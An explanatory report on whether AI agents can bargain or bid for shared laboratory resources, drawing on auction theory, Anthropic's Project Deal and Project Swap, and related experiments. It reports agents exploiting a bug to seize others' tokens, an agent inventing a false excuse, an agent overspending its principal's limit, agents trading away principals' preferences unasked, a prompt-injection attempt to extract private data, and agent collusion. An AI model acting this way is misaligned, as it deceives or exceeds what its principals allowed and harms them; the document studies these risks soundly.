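In the sealed-bid and matching experiments, the agents received an exact value, a noisy estimate of a value common to all bidders, or a complete ranking of four or five options. A laboratory's agent would first have to find out what a session is worth, and if it gets the value wrong, it can still win the wrong session by bidding honestly. The stakes were also notional, since no principal lost an experiment when an agent bid badly. Each sealed-bid auction was a single event, so no agent had to save credits for a more important night, and the results provide little evidence about how well a language model would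 manage a month's budget.

Shah and colleagues also filled each auction with copies of one model, which can hide the damage from bad bidding. If three copies of GPT-4o all bid 85 percent of their values, the copy with the highest value still wins. But two laboratories that share a microscope might use different models, one GPT-4o and the other GPT-5-mini. If a session is worth 50 to the first laboratory and 45 to the second, GPT-4o would bid about 42 and lose, so the session would go to the laboratory that valued it less.

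## Should agents bargain with each other instead of bidding under a central rule?

In an auction, agents can offer only what the designer of the bid form anticipated. Suppose the battery laboratory holds Thursday's microscope session, and the virus laboratory needs it because a sample will decay on Friday. The virus laboratory could offer its own Monday session, 200 hours on its processors and the help of a technician who is good at aligning the beam. An auction for microscope time can't accept that offer, but two agents could agree on it in a few messages, much as Cassini's instrument teams traded mass allowances for power and money.

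Bargaining also works without an auctioneer. A large computing job may need machines from several owners, and an auction among them would need someone to run it. *Automated Negotiation with Decommitment for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Cloud Computing* (An, Lesser and colleagues, 2010) argues that it is hard to find an auctioneer whom self-interested parties will trust.

Hoshino and colleagues found that central matching rules mostly beat free negotiation, but each job seeker in their study wanted a single job and had nothing else to trade. The case for bargaining is stronger when the parties share several resources and value them differently.

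### Giving up what matters less

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) includes a test case that shows what agents can gain by bargaining. Two laboratories must divide 100 processor-hours and 100 microscope-hours. Laboratory A values a processor-hour at 2 and a microscope-hour at 1, while laboratory B values a processor-hour at 1 and a microscope-hour at 2.

| Division | Value to A | Value to B | Total |
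|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each resource to each laboratory | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| All processor-hours to A, all microscope-hours to B | 200 | 200 | 400 |

The even split looks fair but loses a quarter of the possible value. From that split, both laboratories gain 1 each time they swap a microscope-hour for a processor-hour. They would never find these swaps if they bargained over processor time alone, because one laboratory could gain an hour only if the other lost it.

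To find the swaps, each agent has to learn what the other wants, and each has a reason to hide its own preferences. If B pretends to care about processors too, it can hold out for all the microscope time plus 24 processor-hours. A would still get 152, slightly more than from an even split, and B would get 224, but the total would fall to 376.

Albayaydh and Zhao had copies of the same small Llama model negotiate with each other. They tested two models under three sets of rules and ran 30 negotiations for each combination. The table shows the average total value as a percentage of the maximum possible.

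| How the agents negotiated | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 68 | 71 |
| Fixed format for offers and replies | 76 | 84 |
| Fixed format, with software checking each message | 78 | 83 |

The figures for free conversation count failed negotiations as zero. The deals that the agents reached averaged about 75 percent, the same as an even split scores in the example. The comparison is approximate because the experiment varied the valuations, but it suggests that agents talking freely did little better than if they had halved everything. Even the best result in the table achieved only about a third of the possible gain over an even split. In one conversation, the agents settled on 60 units of one resource and 40 of the other, which is close to halving both.

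The same two models did better in a second-price auction for one item, which went to the bidder with the highest value in all 60 trials. The auction was an easier problem than bargaining. The values in the paper's example are 40, 65 and 90, far enough apart that the smaller model's inexact bids did not change who won. Larger models would probably find more of the gains from bargaining than these two did.

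Agreement also gets harder as more parties join. When three agents had to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks within six rounds, they succeeded once in 24 attempts. Albayaydh and Zhao blame this partly on the strict message format they imposed.

### Why some good trades fail

Even perfectly rational agents will miss some worthwhile trades if each keeps its valuation private. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for an owner and a potential buyer of a single item. Each knows only its own valuation, and neither can be sure in advance which of them values the item more. If both take part voluntarily and act in their own interests, and nobody adds money from outside, no procedure can guarantee that the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

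The trouble is that making honesty the best policy requires a subsidy. Suppose the battery laboratory values its Thursday session at 40 credits and the virus laboratory values it at 60. The VCG rule would charge the virus laboratory 40 and pay the battery laboratory 60. Neither could gain by lying, because neither could influence its own price, but someone would have to supply the missing 20 credits. An operator that issues credits could create them, but two laboratories could then pocket 100 new credits by claiming that the session was worth 0 to the seller and 100 to the buyer.

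To see how much is lost without a subsidy, suppose each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The two agents name prices at the same moment. If the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's price, they trade halfway between the two. This game has an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v and a seller with value c name these prices:

offer = ⅔v + 8⅓

asking price = ⅔c + 25

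The virus laboratory's agent therefore offers 48.3 for a session worth 60. Raising the offer by one credit would allow a few more trades, but it would add half a credit to the price of every trade that would have happened anyway. The offer of 48.3 earns the laboratory 6.1 credits on average, while an honest offer of 60 would earn 4.6.

The battery laboratory's agent exaggerates too, asking 51.7 for a session worth 40 to the laboratory. The deal fails, although it would have created 20 credits' worth of value. Under the two formulas, the offer reaches the asking price only when ⅔(v − c) is at least 16⅔, so trade happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25, a quarter of the range.

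Let d be the buyer's value minus the seller's, as a fraction of the range. For positive d, its probability density is 1 − d, so the possible gain and the gain that the agents realise are

∫₀¹ d(1 − d) dd = 1/6 and ∫¼¹ d(1 − d) dd = 9/64

and the second is 27/32 of the first, or about 84 percent. Only nine in sixteen of the worthwhile trades take place, but the missed ones are those with the least to gain. If the session were worth 90 to the virus laboratory and 20 to the battery laboratory, the agents would trade despite their exaggerations.

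Myerson and Satterthwaite also showed that no other procedure does better on average in this case, so neither a cleverer agent nor a central rule imposed on the same two parties would help. Initial ownership matters more. If the facility still owns Thursday's session and has no use for it, a second-price auction gives it to the laboratory that values it most. Once a laboratory owns the session, its private valuation can prevent a trade that would benefit both sides. This is a reason to allocate sessions by a central rule first and leave bargaining for later swaps, especially swaps of several resources that no auction covers.

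### Deals that either side can leave

A deal made on Monday can turn bad by Wednesday if a more urgent job turns up. Banning withdrawal would leave the machines with the less urgent job, but if agents could withdraw without paying, nobody could rely on a deal. The scheme that An and colleagues designed for renting cloud computers lets agents negotiate the price of withdrawing along with the price of the lease.

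The buyer's agent names a price, a withdrawal penalty, the machines it needs and the lease period. The owner's agent accepts or replies with its own prices. If the owner's agent accepts, the buyer's agent can confirm the deal or drop it without penalty, so it can approach many owners at once. After confirmation, either side can withdraw until the lease begins by paying the other the penalty.

In one version, the buyer sets the penalty equal to its expected gain from the deal. Suppose a laboratory has a job worth 120 and rents machines for 100, with a penalty of 20 if the owner withdraws. If someone else then offers 110, the owner keeps the original deal, because withdrawing would bring in 10 more but incur the penalty of 20. If the new offer is 150, the owner withdraws and gains 30 after paying the penalty. The laboratory receives the 20 it would have gained from running its job, and the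 machines go to a job worth more. With a penalty of 5, the owner would have withdrawn for the offer of 110, even though the new job might be worth less than the laboratory's.

The laboratory could overstate its gain to deter the owner from leaving. But it would then owe the same high penalty if its own plans changed, which discourages exaggeration but doesn't rule it out.

In simulated markets with 5 to 20 owners, negotiation produced about 13 percent more total value than either a strategyproof auction or fixed prices. When machines were scarce, low auction prices or low fixed prices let low-value jobs take them early, leaving none for valuable jobs that arrived later. The advantage fell to about 10 percent when agents had to estimate demand themselves. Some markets with low fixed prices completed more jobs than negotiation did.

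An and colleagues allowed withdrawals only under negotiation, so the simulation can't show how much of the 13 percent gain came from bargaining and how much from the freedom to withdraw. An auction with a cancellation fee might achieve much of the same gain. The agents also followed hand-written strategies. A buyer's agent always tried to arrange its job twice, with different owners, and dropped one arrangement when the other began. Arranging it once or three times worked less well, and the few other departures the researchers tried brought no benefit, but a modern agent could try thousands.

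### Radios that had to leave room for each other

Regulators usually keep radio users apart by giving each its own frequencies, which lie idle when the licence holder has nothing to send. From 2016 to 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge to find out whether rival radios could share frequencies that nobody had assigned. In the first preliminary event, radios from 19 teams played 475 matches without human control, according to DARPA (2017). Ten teams reached the championship in October 2019.

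In a championship match, five teams each ran a network of ten radios on a large emulator that imitated settings such as a wildfire or a patrol through the streets of Austin, Texas. Each network had to deliver streams of data at a required speed and within a maximum delay, and it scored points for every second it kept a stream going reliably.

The radios exchanged information but didn't haggle or sign contracts. Each network sent the others messages in a common language, stating which frequencies it was using, where its radios were and an estimate of its own score. *Deep Learning for Frame Error Prediction using a DARPA Spectrum Collaboration Challenge* (2020), by one of the competing teams, adds transmission power to the list. Shea, a leader of the winning University of Florida team, GatorWings, explains in *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing* (2020) that the teams didn't know one another's strategies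 or signal formats.

The scoring gave every team a reason to care about how its rivals did. Embedded Intelligence Research's *Deep Learning Collaborative Radios* (2020), the report of the third-placed team, Zylinium, says that all five teams received the worst team's score until every team had passed a set threshold, after which each received its own. Suppose the threshold is 50 and the teams are earning 80, 70, 65, 60 and 30, so all of them score 30. If the leader gives up some frequencies, so that it earns 70 and the weakest team earns 52, the leader's score rises from 30 to 70.

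Teams built their radios around this rule. Purdue University's *Adaptive Wireless Networks for Spectrally Efficient Communication* (2020) reports that the scoring in the contest's second year led its team to concentrate on raising the worst team's result. *Dynamic and Collaborative Spectrum Sharing*, by Giannoulis, Donato and colleagues, describes another team's radios, which aimed slightly above the second-weakest team's reported score until every team had passed the threshold, and then tried to score as many points as they could.

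The final round changed the incentive, because teams now earned tournament points for their rank in each match. A team that drowned out every other team's signals would at worst cause a draw, while a considerate team could finish last. Zylinium had designed its radios to use as little spectrum as possible, and realised late, from practice matches, that its rivals were taking more than their share. It added two aggressive modes, one that occupied far more spectrum than the team needed to disrupt its rivals, and another that also raised the power of each radio. In one practice match, its network normally used 7 megahertz of a 20 megahertz band, but jumped to 17 whenever the weakest team had reached three quarters of the threshold. Shea lists "channels to jam" among the settings the winning radios could adjust.

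There is little evidence that teams lied in their messages, although they had reasons to. A team that claimed to be struggling could hope that others would make room for it. The organisers checked some reports of scores and spectrum use, and teams had to show in a qualifying test that their reported use roughly matched their transmissions. But Shea notes that a team above the threshold didn't have to report its true score. Some teams also reported wrong positions for their radios, which made them seem impossibly far away. Embedded Intelligence Research doesn't say whether they did this on purpose. Its own software capped every distance at five kilometres. In one match, Zylinium's radios stopped making allowances for a team after it stopped reporting its score, so withholding a score could put a team at a disadvantage.

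GatorWings won the $2 million first prize by a single point, DARPA (2019) announced. DARPA's own programme manager said that the competitors had fitted 3.5 times as many signals into the spectrum as present methods allow, according to RCR Wireless' *DARPA's Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*. A preliminary event the year before had compared free sharing directly with fixed slices. In its last round, each team first used a 5-megahertz slice and then had to beat its own result with the boundaries removed, RCR Wireless reports. In Zylinium's tests, the group did much better when Zylinium's radios could act on other networks' messages than when they only listened for free frequencies.

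In its announcement, DARPA credited the winner's use of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. But according to Shea, rivals changed their strategies so quickly in the last few weeks that the trained algorithm couldn't keep up, and the team switched to hand-written rules. Language model agents might adapt faster, but they would face the same problem if other laboratories kept updating their own agents.

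The contest is good evidence that rival machines can share a resource without a central allocator if someone enforces a well-chosen reward. Their cooperation depended mostly on the reward, since the same radios turned aggressive when it changed. Bandwidth also suits this approach unusually well, because a network that gave up too much could take it back seconds later.

### When nobody enforces a limit

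Researchers have studied unregulated sharing by giving language model agents a *common pool*, a stock that everyone can draw on and that recovers only if they leave enough of it. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds 100 tonnes, and the remaining fish double each month up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tonnes, the lake refills completely. If one catches 15, the remaining 45 tonnes grow back only to 90. If everyone then goes back to catching 10, the lake will be empty in the fifth month.

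GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, tested groups of agents on shared-resource problems involving a fishery, a pasture and pollution. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, according to *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026). *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to models that couldn't reason about the long-term effects of what they took. It also cites a 2025 experiment by Willis and colleagues, in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences preserved the resource better than short-sighted ones.

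Better models may not solve the whole problem, because an agent that reasons well may still overfish deliberately when it works for one principal among several. In the example, the group can repair the damage by catching 8 tonnes each in the next month instead of 10. The agent that took 5 extra tonnes then gives up only 2, so it is still 3 ahead, while the other four give up 8 tonnes between them.

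Agents can do better if they can make binding rules. In a version of the fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents proposed rules and voted on them, and software carried out the ones that passed. Making rules this way raised the proportion of groups in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the lake couldn't feed all five.

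When astronomers request eighteen hours of telescope time for every hour available, no rule can satisfy everyone, as in the second case. But a rejected astronomer can apply again next year, so agreeing to lose may be easier than it was for agents whose survival was at stake. Unlike heavy fishing, heavy use of telescopes and processors today doesn't reduce tomorrow's supply. A shared allowance, such as a monthly token budget that several agents spend, is a closer parallel to the fish.

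*The agents, they just want to talk* describes an informal trial of such an allowance in September 2026. The blogger snats gave five agents running on GPT-5.6 a limited number of output tokens each and a shared pool of 2,000 more. snats told them to live as long as possible and wait for a task, which never came. The first agent to notice that it could draw on the pool rushed to claim the tokens. In one run, the agents later began leaving each other notes about working together.

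In another run, where every message carried its writer's name, the agents also discovered that they could take tokens from one another. Nobody had told them this, and it was possible only because the software mistakenly never checked whose tokens an agent was asking for. One agent took 1,750 tokens from another that had started with 2,000, and agents planned joint raids in the public message file. These were a few runs by one person, and the agents were told to survive and given nothing else to do, which encourages hoarding, so the runs don't show how often a laboratory's agent would behave like this.

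## Do the agents serve the people they bid for?

An agent can fail its laboratory in three ways. It may not know what the laboratory wants, it may know but pursue something else, or it may pursue the right thing but get less of it than a better agent would have. A laboratory that ends up with the wrong session often can't tell which of these happened, and a remedy for one may do little for the others. Researchers have measured agents' knowledge and skill in markets where people traded their own belongings. The evidence on loyalty, meaning whether agents pursue what they know their principals want, is thinner and consists mostly of arguments and anecdotes.

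### What an agent learns in five minutes

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes an experiment in which employees in six of the company's offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they like to read. An agent then represented each employee on a trading floor, where it pitched their book to other people's agents and tried to trade it for one the employee would enjoy.

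The participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with their agent's estimate of it. The two agreed on 61 percent of pairs, while guessing would average 50 percent. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. By comparison, two panel members at the ALMA telescope put a pair of proposals in the same order 56 or 57 percent of the time.

This accuracy is only 22 percent of the way from guessing to perfect knowledge. An agent this accurate, choosing between Monday and Thursday, would pick the wrong session about two weeks in five. The harm might be smaller than this error rate suggests, because the figure counts all pairs equally, and confusing someone's fifth choice with their sixth does them very little harm.

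The agents traded well given what they knew. Anthropic found that the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. If the same is true of agents bidding for time on a shared microscope, a laboratory would gain more from a longer interview than from a better bidding strategy.

In an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one agent interviewed its person for less than ten minutes and then bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste correctly but lacked the information that a second snowboard would be worth very little to him. A ranking of single items would not have revealed this. Microscope sessions have the same problem, since a Thursday session may be useless to a laboratory that doesn't also get Friday.

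### Asking about combinations

*Preference elicitation* is economists' term for finding out what someone wants by asking or watching them. An agent can hardly ask the plant laboratory to value each of the 4,095 combinations of sessions in a week.

The agent can instead ask the researcher what makes a session useful. Suppose the researcher answers that the samples take three hours to cool, so only whole days are useful, that any day will do, and that two days are enough. The value of a combination of sessions then depends only on whether it contains no whole days, one, or at least two, so the agent needs two numbers instead of 4,095, the value of one whole day and the value of two.

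A language model is well suited to learning what people want because they can explain their preferences and reasons in sentences, which a bidding form doesn't allow. But the agent may misread an explanation. If it takes "two days" to mean any four half-days, it will assign the right values to the wrong combinations of time slots. It can check by asking whether, for example, four separate mornings would do. It can also look for contradictions between answers. If a researcher values Tuesday at 30 credits and Thursday at 40, but picks Tuesday when both cost 25, the agent needs to recheck those answers.

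The allocation rule affects how much the agent has to ask the researcher. Suppose the agent knows only that Thursday is worth between 40 and 70 credits. If the price rises step by step and the last rival drops out at 35, the agent wins without asking anything. It has to ask only if the price passes 40, and then only whether Thursday is worth more than the current price. In a sealed second-price auction, the agent must choose one bid in advance, and any question it skips may leave the researcher worse off.

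An agent can also learn from the sample logs, bookings and cancellations that a laboratory builds up by using a microscope every week. But old bookings show what the laboratory requested, not what it needed. If the battery laboratory has spent years asking for twice as much time as it can use, an agent that learns from its records will also ask for twice as much.

### Secrets an agent has to keep

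An agent that knows its principal well can also reveal more to rivals. Suppose the virus laboratory hopes to get Thursday's session for 40 credits but would pay 60 if it had to. Its agent needs both numbers to know when to haggle and when to walk away. If the battery laboratory's agent learns that the limit is 60, it can ask for 59.

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten recent models behave when they know more about the other side. Copies of the same model played each other, each trying to maximise its own gain. In one game, two agents with different stocks of two resources could swap them. When each agent knew only which resource the other valued more, GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7 percent of the possible gains. This suggests that current models have largely overcome the difficulty small Llama models had with such swaps. When the agents knew each other's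 exact values, its share fell to 90.8 percent.

Exact values let an agent find a trade that was better for itself and still acceptable to the other side, but worse for the two together. In one conversation between copies of Claude Sonnet 5, agents that knew only each other's rankings swapped two units for two and achieved the highest possible total. With exact values, one of them held out for two units in exchange for one, and the total fell by a quarter. On average, Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with exact values, rising from 72.1 to 85.6 percent, because they helped it find good trades.

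The losses were larger in an auction where three buyers and three sellers each named one price simultaneously. Software paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6 percent of the possible gains when agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked by value and cost, but 64.1 percent when they knew the exact values and costs. Grok 4.7's share fell from 97.4 to 62.1 percent. For example, if both sides know that a session is worth 40 to its owner and 60 to a buyer, the owner may ask for 55 while the buyer offers 45, and the deal fails.

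Rivals may also try to extract information that an agent hasn't shared. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over jobs and leases, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese report based on a Financial Times story. In one, an agent tried to get its opponent to reveal private information through *prompt injection*, which means sending text designed to make another model follow the sender's instructions. A laboratory that sends a sealed bid to the operator avoids this risk because its agent never has to talk to a rival.

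### When the other side has a better agent

For Project Deal, Anthropic recruited 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy and how they would like to bargain. For a week in December 2025, their agents traded on the office's messaging system without consulting anyone. In the market whose deals were to be honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then brought in the goods and exchanged them.

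Three other markets ran at the same time with the same people and goods. In the real market and one of the others, everyone had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. The table shows how much difference the stronger model made.

| Outcome | Difference with the stronger model | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
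|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Chance that an item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher | 37.8% |

The median item cost $12 and the mean was about $20, so the price differences amount to roughly an eighth of the mean price. Some individual gaps were much wider: the same broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price estimates cover only completed deals, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate Opus's effect if its agents also picked better opportunities, though a laboratory would probably count that as skill too.

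The stronger agents' extra deals may have come at the expense of the weaker ones. The four markets averaged about 196 deals each (782 in total), and the real market, where everyone had Opus, had slightly fewer than that. Weak agents therefore don't seem to have reduced the amount of trade, although a single market is too little evidence to be sure.

The people with weaker agents didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, gives a plausible reason: people see the deal their agent made but not the one a better agent would have made. That would be true in an ordinary market, but participants in this experiment saw all four sets of results before ranking them, without knowing which models had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one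 mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be chance. Perhaps they cared more about which things they got than about paying two dollars too much.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more for their items, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions but were assigned models at random.

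Anthropic tested instructions more thoroughly in Project Swap by rerunning every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model again affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. But agents told to be tough and unsparing had a slight advantage, 凤凰网 reports, so the earlier experiment may have been too small to detect it.

An older study, summarised in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), found smaller effects on prices. In its simulated retail negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more than when the agents were equally strong, and sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14 percent of their profit. These figures are closer than they look, because a small change in price can be a large change in profit. If a phone costs its seller $800 and sells for $1,000, a $28 price cut is 2.8 percent of the price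 but 14 percent of the profit. The gap in Project Deal may be larger because goods such as a used folding bike have no list price to limit the bargaining. A microscope session has no list price either, unless the operator publishes the prices of past sessions.

### Choosing an agent when rivals choose too

If better agents win more, laboratories will want to buy them. Suppose a better agent costs $500 a month and, against a weaker one, wins $1,000 worth of sessions a month that would otherwise have gone to the rival laboratory. Buying the agent is worthwhile whether or not the rival buys one too, because the laboratory either gains $1,000 or avoids losing $1,000. If both buy one, they divide the sessions as before, and each spends $500 a month more.

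Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, worry about an arms race of this kind, in which those with the most computing power, data and skill pull further ahead. But competition can also make people spend too little on their agents. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, treat the choice of agent as a game that the principals play before their agents meet. In their main example, two parties bargain over a contract. A stronger model makes the contract more valuable to both, but each party pays for its own model. The second party can also give its agent a tool that looks up market prices, which increases that party's share. Each cell shows what the first and second party earn.

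| Second party's choice | First party chooses strong | First party chooses cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3.91 and 4.23 | 4.84 and 2.24 |
| Cheap | 3.41 and 4.81 | 4.62 and 3.85 |
| Strong, with tool | 2.82 and 4.64 | 4.05 and 2.36 |
| Cheap, with tool | 2.51 and 5.04 | 3.90 and 3.90 |

The first party earns more with the cheap model in every row. The second party earns most with the cheap model and the tool in both columns. So each ends up with 3.90, although both would have earned more with strong models and no tool. If a platform banned the tool, both would still choose cheap models, but their combined earnings would rise from 7.80 to 8.47. The second party's earnings would fall slightly, to 3.85, so it would have a reason to oppose the ban.

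Madmon and Tennenholtz chose these payoffs to illustrate the point. Whether principals overspend or underspend in practice depends on what a better agent does. An agent that finds swaps nobody else had noticed makes everyone better off, and its owner gets only part of the benefit, whereas winning Thursday's session from a rival adds nothing to the total benefit. With a fixed number of sessions and far too many requests, most of the return on a better agent probably comes from winning sessions that others wanted.

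Principals must also choose agents that can deal with one another. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, a party with a powerful model prefers free conversation, while a party with a small model prefers fixed forms, and both lose if they choose differently. A mediator could toss a coin and announce the format, and neither party would gain by ignoring the result. Or it could promise to compensate any party that uses free conversation when the other uses forms. If the promised sum is large enough, each party does best to choose conversation whatever the other does, so the mediator never has to pay.

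### Whose agent is it?

An agent may serve someone other than the laboratory that uses it. Stocker and Lehr use the term *shadow principals* for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests may shape an agent's behaviour without its user knowing. If a company that rents out processors also supplies the agent that bids for them, the agent could pay a little more than necessary every time without any single purchase looking wrong. Stocker and Lehr add that the better an agent serves its user, the more the user will trust it, and the more damage it could do later. Their case rests on reasoning and on experience with search engines and social media, which gives good grounds for suspicion but doesn't show how often bidding agents favour their suppliers.

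It may also be unclear who within a laboratory is the principal. A doctoral student may need Thursday's session to finish a thesis, while the director wants to save credits for April. An agent that has interviewed only the director can follow the director's wishes faithfully and still fail the student. The laboratory has to decide whose wishes count before it can judge whether the agent followed them.

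Not every principal wants the best price. One participant in Project Deal told Claude that the other traders were coworkers, so it was important to seem nice and not like a haggler. Laboratories that share a microscope also deal with each other repeatedly, and some would rather lose an occasional session than become known for ruthless bargaining.

Agents also do things that their principals didn't ask for and don't see. In Project Deal, one agent offered another person's agent a day with its owner's dog. An agent falsely explained a delay by saying it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. The false excuse did no harm here, and the outing went ahead. But if a laboratory's agent invented a decaying sample to explain an urgent request to a facility, it would be giving false information on the laboratory's behalf,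 even though nobody in the laboratory had decided to lie.

In a study that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The buyer's agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900, which was $400 more than the buyer wanted to spend. The agent may have misunderstood the limit or given it less weight than closing a deal, and the buyer couldn't have told which from the outside.

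A third danger is that an agent agrees too readily. Anthropic reports that when it let a version of Claude run a small shop in its office, employees talked the agent into selling goods, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded an AI shopkeeper in their newsroom to give away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock. Anthropic's early losses involved a model that is now several generations old, and the people in both cases were testing the agents for fun. A rival laboratory would have a stronger motive to manipulate an agent.

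凤凰网 reports that in the book swap, some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books their people had ranked lower so that every agent would get one. Many participants in an office book swap might approve. But if a laboratory's agent gave up its Thursday slot so that everyone could have something, the laboratory would have lost that time without being consulted.

### From snowboards to microscope sessions

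Experiments with household goods could overstate or understate how well agents would perform when bargaining for time on a shared microscope. The traders in both Anthropic experiments were colleagues at the company that made the agents, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. Project Deal's market also wasn't especially competitive. More than 500 items were on offer and most didn't sell, so a person who missed one bike could hope for another. At an oversubscribed facility, laboratories compete for every session.

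An agent may find it easier to learn what its principal needs at a facility than to learn a reader's taste in novels, which is hard to explain even to a friend. If it has access to the laboratory's log, it can look up whether a sample will decay by Friday. But a laboratory's needs change faster than a reader's preferences, which generally last the week. A failed experiment on Wednesday makes Monday's interview out of date.

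A gap in skill would matter more because it would recur. Suppose a laboratory with a weak agent always paid 12 percent more per session than its neighbours, about the gap between buyers in Project Deal. Its credits for twelve months would then buy less than eleven months' worth of sessions. The laboratory would have trouble noticing. Anthropic used 782 deals to estimate the price gap, and a laboratory that made one deal a week would take fifteen years to make that many. Sessions on one microscope are more alike than the goods traded in Project Deal, so fewer deals might be enough, but a laboratory would still learn little from a few months of bookings about whether its agent was weak or unlucky.

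### Closing the gaps

An operator could give every laboratory the same agent, much as equal credits give every laboratory the same budget. This would stop richer laboratories from buying better representation, but results would still be unequal because some laboratories would explain their needs better than others. Identical agents can also strike lopsided bargains. Erdogan and colleagues had copies of one model bargain over a single item in up to six messages, scoring an even split as 1 and a failure to agree as 0. Grok 4.7 averaged 0.71 when the two sides knew only whether a deal was possible, but 0.17 when they knew each other's limits. The last message could only accept or reject, so the agent that made the final offer could demand nearly everything, which may explain part of the drop. Any bias that the shared agent's supplier introduced would also affect every laboratory at once.

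Rules that leave little to skill are a better way to deal with unequal agents. A folding bike's price can depend on how well an agent tells a story, but in a sealed second-price auction the winner's price depends only on the other bids. Zhu and colleagues found that recent models bid within a few cents of their true values in such auctions, provided that the instructions describe the rule in familiar terms. A trusted agent could in theory make honesty safe under other rules too, but here that trust is in doubt. No rule makes up for an agent's ignorance of what its principal values. If Thursday is worth 60 credits to the laboratory and its agent believes it is worth 30, the agent will honestly bid 30 and lose.

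Another remedy is to have people approve large commitments. Anthropic has been considering how often a negotiating agent should check with its user, according to sources cited by 凤凰网. It has also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. But approval is only useful if the person thinks independently. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude's coding agent. They chose the option the agent favoured 86 percent of the time, although that option was picked at random.

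The analysts may still have been right, since such choices often have more than one reasonable answer. But a researcher whose agent recommends bidding 60 credits for a Thursday session will probably agree, even if Tuesday would have been as good at half the price. The same influence could make researchers' answers to the agent's questions less reliable. If the agent says Thursday looks best and then asks whether it is worth 60 credits, a researcher who says yes may be agreeing with the agent without telling it what they prefer. Having the researcher choose a session before seeing the agent's recommendation might help.

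Software can enforce a spending limit without relying on anyone's judgement. If the agent's payment software had refused anything over $500, the iPhone purchase would have failed. A laboratory could cap each bid at 50 credits and require a person to lift the cap. Such limits prevent overspending, but they don't stop an agent from buying the wrong sessions within its budget.

To detect that, a laboratory needs evidence other than the agent's own account. The operator of a sealed-bid auction can supply it, because it has all the bids and can calculate whether a different bid from the laboratory would have won Thursday's session, and at what price. The operator should tell each laboratory only about that laboratory's bids, since Mirage's published results helped one user to exploit the auction. Negotiations are harder to check this way, because a different opening offer would have changed what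 the other agent said afterwards. Anthropic could find out what other agents would have achieved only by running the whole market again.

The operator can also compare agents across laboratories. If twenty laboratories each made one deal a week, they would record 782 deals in about nine months. The comparison would be rougher than Anthropic's, in which people were assigned the better model at random. Well-funded laboratories would tend to choose stronger agents, and they might want different sessions or plan further ahead. The operator would have to allow for those differences before blaming an agent for a laboratory's poor results.

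## Will the agents collude?

An agent can serve its own laboratory faithfully and still harm others by cooperating with a rival's agent. Suppose the virus and battery laboratories both want the microscope on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Their agents might agree by message that one will bid only on Tuesdays and the other only on Thursdays. They might also settle into this pattern without communicating, because each learns that the other will not bid on its day as long as it does the same. Economists call this *tacit* coordination. Or both agents might run on the same model and bid low at the same times because they reason alike, with neither taking the other into account.

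The operator may see similar bids in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Blocking messages can prevent an explicit agreement, but it doesn't stop two copies of one model from bidding alike. Antitrust law has a similar limit because it generally requires an agreement, as Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects*.

### Lying together

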